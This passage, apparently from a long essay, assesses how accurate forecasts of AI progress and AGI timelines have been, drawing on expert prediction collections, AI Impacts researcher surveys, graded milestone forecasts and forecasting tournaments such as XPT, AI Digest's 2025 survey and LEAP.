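Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to doubt experts, independent of the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats often, they soon learn whether they were right, and they can break the problem into parts. Weather forecasters, for example, find out the next day whether it rained. AGI will arrive at most once, and people forecasting it have had no feedback. The only clear point Armstrong and Sotala found in the experts' favour was that people expect some errors in this kind of task.

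This and the size of the disagreements are good reasons for low confidence in any one expert's date. Forecasts in the collection were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong. But the argument doesn't show that outsiders predict as well as experts, since outsiders get no feedback either and know less about the technology. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also points out that the group had not checked how inaccurate experts are in fields like this one, and that a set of forecasts can be informative as a whole even if most of them are far off.

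By June 2015, that page carried a warning that the comparison of experts with non-experts was in doubt. In their 2026 study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues still quote the original conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", without mentioning the error. Without that comparison, the collection gives no reason to think experts are better or worse than other people at predicting when AGI will arrive.

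### Why failed forecasts look short

The comparison with failed forecasts has a different problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates with a hypothetical example. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30, and that AI has not arrived by the start of 2010.

| Forecast | Number made, 1980 to 2009 | Number failed by the start of 2010 |
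|---|---|---|
| AI in 10 years | 30 | 20 |
| AI in 20 years | 30 | 10 |
| AI in 30 years | 30 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the failed forecasts are for ten years and one-third are for twenty, while the full set has equal numbers of ten-, twenty- and thirty-year forecasts. The failed forecasts therefore average about 13 years, compared with 20 for the full set. The averages differ only because short forecasts come due sooner. If AI had still not arrived by 2040, all 90 forecasts would have failed and the two averages would be the same.

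So if forecasters' habits stay the same, the failed forecasts should give shorter timelines than the full set. But Armstrong and Sotala found that the two looked alike. Taken at face value, this means that habits had changed, with recent forecasters giving fewer distant dates than earlier ones. That undermines their argument that recent forecasts probably shared the flaws of the failed ones because the two looked alike. With only 15 failed forecasts, though, the resemblance is too loose to support much of a conclusion either way.

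A better test is to compare all old forecasts, failed or not, directly with newer ones. AI Impacts did this with its cleaned version of the collection. It had removed survey results, duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It had also added some forecasts that the original search missed, which left 65. Instead of Armstrong's midpoints, it recorded the earliest date by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not.

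The typical predicted wait for AI stayed about the same over time, or grew very slightly. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the number of years it predicted until AI was 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. If everyone had always predicted 2030, the correlation would have been −1, because the wait would have shrunk by one year every year. Forecasts from before and after 2000 also had similar spreads. But most of the 65 forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence about longer periods.

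All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. The founders of the field who published dates were probably more optimistic than later forecasters, but they may not have been typical of their time, because the median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was fifty years.

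AI Impacts thinks that predicting the same wait in every decade is some sign that forecasters ignore the evidence, but notes that a reasonable person could do the same. For someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it has still not arrived after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median date is twenty years away. If AI has not arrived ten years later and the yearly chance still seems right, the median is again twenty years away. The forecaster would need a reason to keep the 3.4%, because years without AI suggest a lower figure and progress in the field suggests a higher one. If these two effects roughly cancel out, the predicted date will keep moving back without anyone having made a mistake.

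### Do people date AI just before their own deaths?

A less charitable theory is that forecasters want AI to arrive in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the years the forecasters would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

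Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) turned this into a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Kelly gathered all the dated predictions of the Singularity he could find, and half of them fell within the forecaster's expected lifetime. But he assumed that everyone would live to 100, whereas Maes had assumed 70, and a longer assumed lifespan makes it easier for a prediction to fit the law.

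Some forecasts fit the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". But of the 55 forecasts for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years either side of the forecaster's expected death.

In the cleaned data, the correlation between forecasters' ages and their predicted wait for AI was −0.017, which is practically zero. If people predicted that AI would arrive around the end of their own lives, the correlation should be strongly negative, because a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about ten.

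Maes may still have been right about the people she studied, but nobody can check because her data is lost. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that wishful thinking might affect predictions of mind copying more than predictions of human-level AI, because copying a mind could directly save someone from death. For human-level AI, the law has little support beyond the trivial point that many people expect to live to see it.

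### How fixed is the twenty-year distance?

The claim that AI is always twenty years away has a plausible-sounding explanation, which *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) reproduces from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Twenty years is soon enough to get attention and long enough for several breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. A forecast of five or ten years is harder to defend, because most technologies that will matter that soon are already in limited use. Bostrom adds that twenty years may be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, so a bold prediction carries little risk to their reputation.

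The data on forecasters' ages count against the part about careers. If people chose dates near their retirement, older forecasters would have predicted shorter waits, but they did not. The part about attention could still be true, but nobody has tested it separately.

Forecasts are also less concentrated around twenty years than the slogan implies. In the original collection, 36% of forecasts were for 16 to 25 years ahead. After AI Impacts cleaned the data and applied its own interpretation of the statements, the same share covered a wider range, from 10 to 25 years, and 22% of forecasts were for more than 75 years ahead. AI researchers who were not working on AGI, the closest group to ordinary experts in the collection, were almost as likely to give a date more than 75 years away as one 10 to 25 years away.

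Some of the clustering may reflect whose forecasts were collected. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sets of people: the earliest AI scientists (5), the close-knit futurists of the 1990s (18), and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). Kruel's interviewees were varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, which had also commissioned the search for forecasts. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set.

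People who volunteer a date in public also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people and estimated the gap at roughly a decade. People with a surprising view have more reason to publish it, and a prediction that AI is very far off is rarely newsworthy. A collection of published statements will therefore make forecasters as a whole look more optimistic than they are.

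Forecasts made since 2020 are the best evidence that the predicted wait for AI is not fixed. Sarma and colleagues repeat the old pattern of a constant wait, warning that the data are limited, but they also give figures that don't fit it. The Metaculus community's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the wait fell from fifty years to seven. AI researchers' median for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which cut the wait from 38 years to 24. If these groups had always said "twenty years", their dates would have moved a year later every year, but they moved more than a decade earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years.

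The shift shows that forecasters were responding to something, most obviously to AI systems that people could try for themselves, but the new dates could still be wrong because whole groups can become too optimistic together. Many of the shortest forecasts now meet Bostrom's condition for dates less than ten years away, because they extrapolate from technology already in use.

Some forecasts still put AI about twenty years away. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that its expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, 24 years ahead. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought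 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median date would be some years later.

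## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

Published forecasts come only from people who volunteered them. Surveys reduce this selection bias by asking everyone in a chosen group the same question, but the results still depend on the group and how the question is worded.

Two early polls show how much the choice of group can matter. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the one that founded the field. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought it would take more than fifty years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI were far more optimistic. They gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research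 by 2045. Even they were too cautious about the exam, since by 2023 GPT-4 scored close to human experts on much harder exams.

Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample, so in 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to four groups. They asked for the years by which respondents thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed, defining HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions.

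| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 highly cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The combined median date was 2040, with a 10% date of 2022 and a 90% date of 2075. Three of the four groups gave dates close to 2050, but the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, enough to pull the overall median to its own date. Its members already believed that general AI was worth pursuing directly. They also knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted their conferences, which probably helps explain their high response rate.

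### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys, inviting researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions, and from 2023 it also invited researchers who had published in four more conferences and journals. Its definition of HLMI covered every task, which made it much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes below.

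| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts did not publish the results of its 2024 survey until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the median forecast from the 2022 survey as 2059, a year earlier than the figure in the 2023 survey paper.

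The biggest change was the 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between them. The wording had hardly changed, so it can't explain the fall, but the wider pool of respondents might explain some of it.

The pattern of changes suggests that most of the fall was a reaction to chatbots. Respondents in both years also predicted dates for 32 narrower milestones, and 21 of these moved earlier. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, reported that the date for an AI-written bestseller moved from after 2050 to just before 2030. The dates for driving a truck and for running a race against humans moved only slightly. If the new respondents had simply been more optimistic, the dates for these physical tasks should have moved more.

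### Why full automation comes so much later

The median forecast for full automation of labour was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. These dates are hard to reconcile with the ones for HLMI, which were 69 years earlier in the 2023 survey and 56 years earlier in the 2024 survey. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than any worker should be able to do every occupation too.

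Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This misreads the question, because AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, though some may have considered adoption anyway. Portfolio reports that the surveyors don't know why the gap is so large, but they think the definitions and the way they asked the questions contribute.

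The gap is much smaller at the early end. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Most of the disagreement is therefore about when AI will arrive if it does not arrive soon, and people have little basis for choosing between 2050 and 2120.

### How wording moves the date

Even for a single event, the answer depends on how the surveyor asks. AI Impacts gives some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which the event will be that likely. It gives the others a year and asks how likely the event is by then. It assigns respondents to the two versions at random, so the groups should hold the same views on average.

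In the 2016 survey, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years should have said about 50%, but their median was 30%. The same gap appeared for a narrower task, writing a song that reaches the top forty. Respondents asked for a date gave it a 50% chance within ten years, while those asked for a probability gave it 27.5% over the same period.

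This pattern is common but not universal. Levermore (2023), who later graded the 2016 survey, compared the two versions for ten tasks. Asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five tasks, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in framing can move the date for a given event by ten to fifteen years. The HLMI median fell by about as much between 2022 and 2023.

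A survey's forecast also depends on how the surveyors combine the answers. AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve of rising probability and then averages the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 35% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The median is only 35%, so a forecast based on medians would reach 50% later. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, rates the choice between averages and medians as having a high impact on the result, but rates confidence that switching to medians would be an improvement as very low.

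### Grading the 2016 milestones

None of these surveys' median dates for HLMI has passed, but respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, and some of those dates were only a few years away. Levermore checked these forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. AI Impacts had called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to. He therefore used the probability respondents had given that a task would be feasible within 5.5 years of the survey, which left one more year for a laboratory to carry it out.

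He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and he estimated that respondents had expected about 9. His table of results can be grouped by how likely respondents thought each task was:

| Median respondent's probability | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Respondents had given only three points for each task, the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Levermore rounded down to the nearest of these, except that he rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. This leaves 24 tasks at 10%, of which AI had done six, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The Brier score is then

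(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

The respondents' score of about 0.21 was somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. A forecaster who knew in advance that AI would do 31% of the tasks, but not which ones, could also have scored about 0.21 by saying 31% every time. Real forecasters don't know this in advance, and Levermore thinks his shortcuts made the respondents' score 5 to 10% worse than it should be. Still, the respondents showed more skill at judging the overall pace of progress than at picking which tasks would come first.

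Levermore also tested whether the respondents had been too early or too late overall. Lengthening every forecast by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and shortening them by the same factor worsened it to 0.29, so the overall pace was about right. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31, which he took as a sign that respondents had some idea which areas would advance fastest. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so this evidence is weaker than he thought.

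The errors on individual tasks were large but roughly cancelled out, because language and programming abilities came sooner than expected and games and robotics abilities came later. By early 2023, AI could do six tasks that respondents had expected in about 2026, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as a human and answering open-ended questions. Levermore counted four other tasks as not yet done, though respondents had given AI at least an even chance of doing each by then: beating the best humans at the video game *StarCraft*, beating them at *Angry Birds*, playing Atari games well after twenty minutes of practice, and folding laundry.

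Several of the 32 verdicts are open to dispute. Levermore counted only what laboratories had shown publicly, although the question was about what they could do, so his total is probably too low. He also marked "high marks for a high school essay" as not done, three months after ChatGPT's release. He explained each decision in an appendix and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 completed tasks.

The finding that researchers forecast fairly well depends on how a few borderline tasks are judged. Counting one more task as completed adds 0.025 to the Brier score if respondents had given it a 10% chance, and nothing if they had given it 50%. If respondents had given every disputed task a 10% chance, the score would be 0.14 with 7 tasks completed and 0.34 with 15, which is worse than always answering 50%.

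Some milestones in the later surveys are now close to their forecast dates. In 2023 researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model (adapt it by further training) without help. Progress in programming suggests that these dates were not too early. By April 2026, AI systems could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

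### Mathematics

The researchers' clearest miss was in mathematics, which they repeatedly rated as one of the hardest things for AI to do. In 2016 they expected AI to come up with and prove theorems worthy of a top journal in about 2066, the most distant date for any task. The second most distant was about 2051, for winning the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates.

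By 2023, researchers expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years, and the task they expected to take longest was now solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, at 27 years. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists this among the four tasks, out of 39, that they expected to take more than ten years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians had solved only one in more than twenty years. The researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve such a problem.

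In December 2024, the surveyed AI researchers' median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, Todd reports. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published that forecast. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

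If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the median date was about 28 years too late. That date marks only a 50% chance, so the size of the error depends on how likely respondents thought an early solution was. If the yearly chance were constant, a 50% date of 2054 would imply a chance of about 4% by September 2026. A 4% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. With 39 tasks, even a well-calibrated group would normally have one or two surprises of this size. But researchers had also expected publishable theorems to take decades, so they were wrong about AI's progress in mathematics as a whole.

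Their forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for HLMI moved five years earlier while the date for a Millennium-type problem moved about four years later. On the 2024 medians, machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, including mathematical research, for twelve years before they solved such a problem. That is possible, since human mathematicians might also need more than twelve years, but it would be odd for cheap, tireless and better mathematicians to make so little difference. Part of the explanation may be that AI Impacts shows most questions to only a fraction of its respondents, so a median can move by a few years by chance alone.

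Others made the same mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert in a separate group gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That forecast was earlier, but for an easier event. Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, such as those in the benchmark FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

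### What do the answers measure?

If a small change of wording moves the answers by a decade, most respondents probably do not have a settled date in mind and work out a rough answer when asked. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts much of this criticism. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the surveys' weaknesses.

Grace gives two reasons for surveying researchers anyway. The first is that people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about it, and the surveys showed that this was false. They could show this even if the researchers' forecasts were inaccurate. The second is that governments have to guess about the future whether they speed up a technology or regulate it. Grace thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the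 dates as rough estimates.

The second argument works only if the group's combined guess is reasonably good. Combining many guesses cancels out early and late errors, like those in Levermore's grading, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. In mathematics, nearly everyone predicted dates that were too late. Nobody can yet tell whether the errors in forecasts of HLMI will mostly cancel out or be shared.

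Changes between surveys are easier to interpret than any single date. AI Impacts uses almost the same wording each time, so any bias from the wording should affect every survey similarly. The shift from 2061 to 2042 is therefore good evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, even if both dates are unreliable.

Low response rates are another common objection. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called Lilly pointed out that only 15% of those invited had taken part. Lilly suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace replied in the FAQ that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. She also cited an analysis of other surveys that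 would predict a response rate of about 10% for a survey sent to so many people.

These replies mostly concern the survey's questions about the dangers of AI. The median dates may be later than researchers as a whole would give, judging by what is known about the people the surveys missed. In 2023, people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Those researchers can see new systems before anyone else, and the heads of their companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does.

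## How have forecasting contests and panels done since 2021?

Most of the dates in these surveys are too far away to check, so since 2021 several groups have asked people to predict AI progress over the next few years. Forecasters give a number or a probability, which can be scored once the result is known.

An early contest produced one of the largest misses. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

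| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect it to reach 52% until 2025. Steinhardt thought even that was surprisingly fast. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range the forecasters considered 90% likely.

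The MATH error looks so large partly because Google's model Minerva, which set the new record, happened to come out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic.

The prizes also came to about $20 per person per question, which gave the forecasters little reason to work hard, and Hypermind limited how wide a range they could enter. But a better-paid group without that limit was surprised too. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would beat what Minerva reached in 2022.

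Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which he graded in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. His forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, and the Metaculus community did a little better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July 2022. In the reasoning he published beforehand, Steinhardt named most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but he overlooked that newer models would learn from more data.

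So some forecasters corrected their mistake within a year. But Steinhardt and Metaculus made these forecasts just after Minerva's results had shown how fast scores could rise, and two benchmarks are too few to show that their forecasts had become reliable.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Superforecasters are people chosen for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about world events. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That record provides little evidence of whether they can predict a fast-changing technology several years ahead.

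In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

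| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

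These four results came from one burst of progress in language models, so they are not four independent tests. The experts' probabilities imply a 0.2% chance of all four happening if the results were independent, and a chance as high as 8.6% if one underlying cause decided them all. The right figure is probably closer to 8.6%, which makes the experts' record poor but not absurd.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. These results are better evidence on whether expertise helps than MIRI's old collection of forecasts, although they cover only the first three years.

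Individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favoured these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A general reluctance to believe in rapid change therefore can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

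The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks, including human extinction, were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore did not show whose views on those risks to trust, as the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. Only 38 questions have been answered, so a link may still appear when the next group comes due in 2030.

Participants also predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test and meet three other requirements. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the nine AI experts. Some teams argued for later dates, citing the poor record of AI forecasts, including Kurzweil's mistakes, and what they saw as an optimistic bias on Metaculus. Those past failures helped persuade some superforecasters to expect slow progress, and their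 own forecasts of near-term AI progress later proved too low.

The superforecasters' long-range answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. They gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar extent. The different definitions could explain that gap, but answers also varied within the survey. There, 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, while 38% agreed that it would arrive within fifty years, a deadline only two years later.

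### What people expected of 2025

A survey for 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited a very different group, 421 forecasters who were mostly social media followers and newsletter readers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so this was a test of people who already expected fast progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
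|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
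| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The later figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath come from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while people were still answering the survey.

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the nearly perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. The median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. These errors cancelled out when AI Digest combined the forecasts. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, which makes scores from before and after the change harder to compare.

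Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench more clearly than on any other benchmark. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a model good at hacking competitions might attract unwelcome attention from regulators or the public.

Revenue was a bigger surprise. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure they were given was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Even tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual result.

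About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions, 77% of these ranges contained it. The share was about 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but 58% for revenue.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so these forecasts get a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Respondents particularly underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training create one of these weapons.

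People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group was slightly more accurate, but a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if there were no real difference between the groups.

This result is limited evidence about AGI dates, because almost everyone in the survey expected HLMI by 2040, so the group with longer timelines contained few real sceptics. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can also disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about what high scores mean.

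### The expert panel

The survey for 2025 attracted AI enthusiasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute chose a broader group for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, LEAP has regularly surveyed more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The surveys are due to continue until 2028.

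In the first three rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Experts' forecasts differed little by field. Of 408 comparisons between groups such as economists and computer scientists, 7.8% showed a statistically significant gap, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This counts against the common idea that economists are more sceptical about AI than the people who build it, although only 20 of the industry experts worked for the five leading companies.

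The panel's first report worded one forecast in a way that was easy to misunderstand. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario, out of three, as the best description of the world in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the report described as a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. But someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario might think it has almost no chance of winning the most votes. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the difference.

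AI quickly exceeded several of the panel's benchmark forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the test was very small. A reader of that article pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, and none had solved more than one.

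Todd joined the panel in 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his forecasts with those of the other groups. The table combines his comparison with the panel's reports.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Panel members | Todd | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025, by Todd's figures |
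| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
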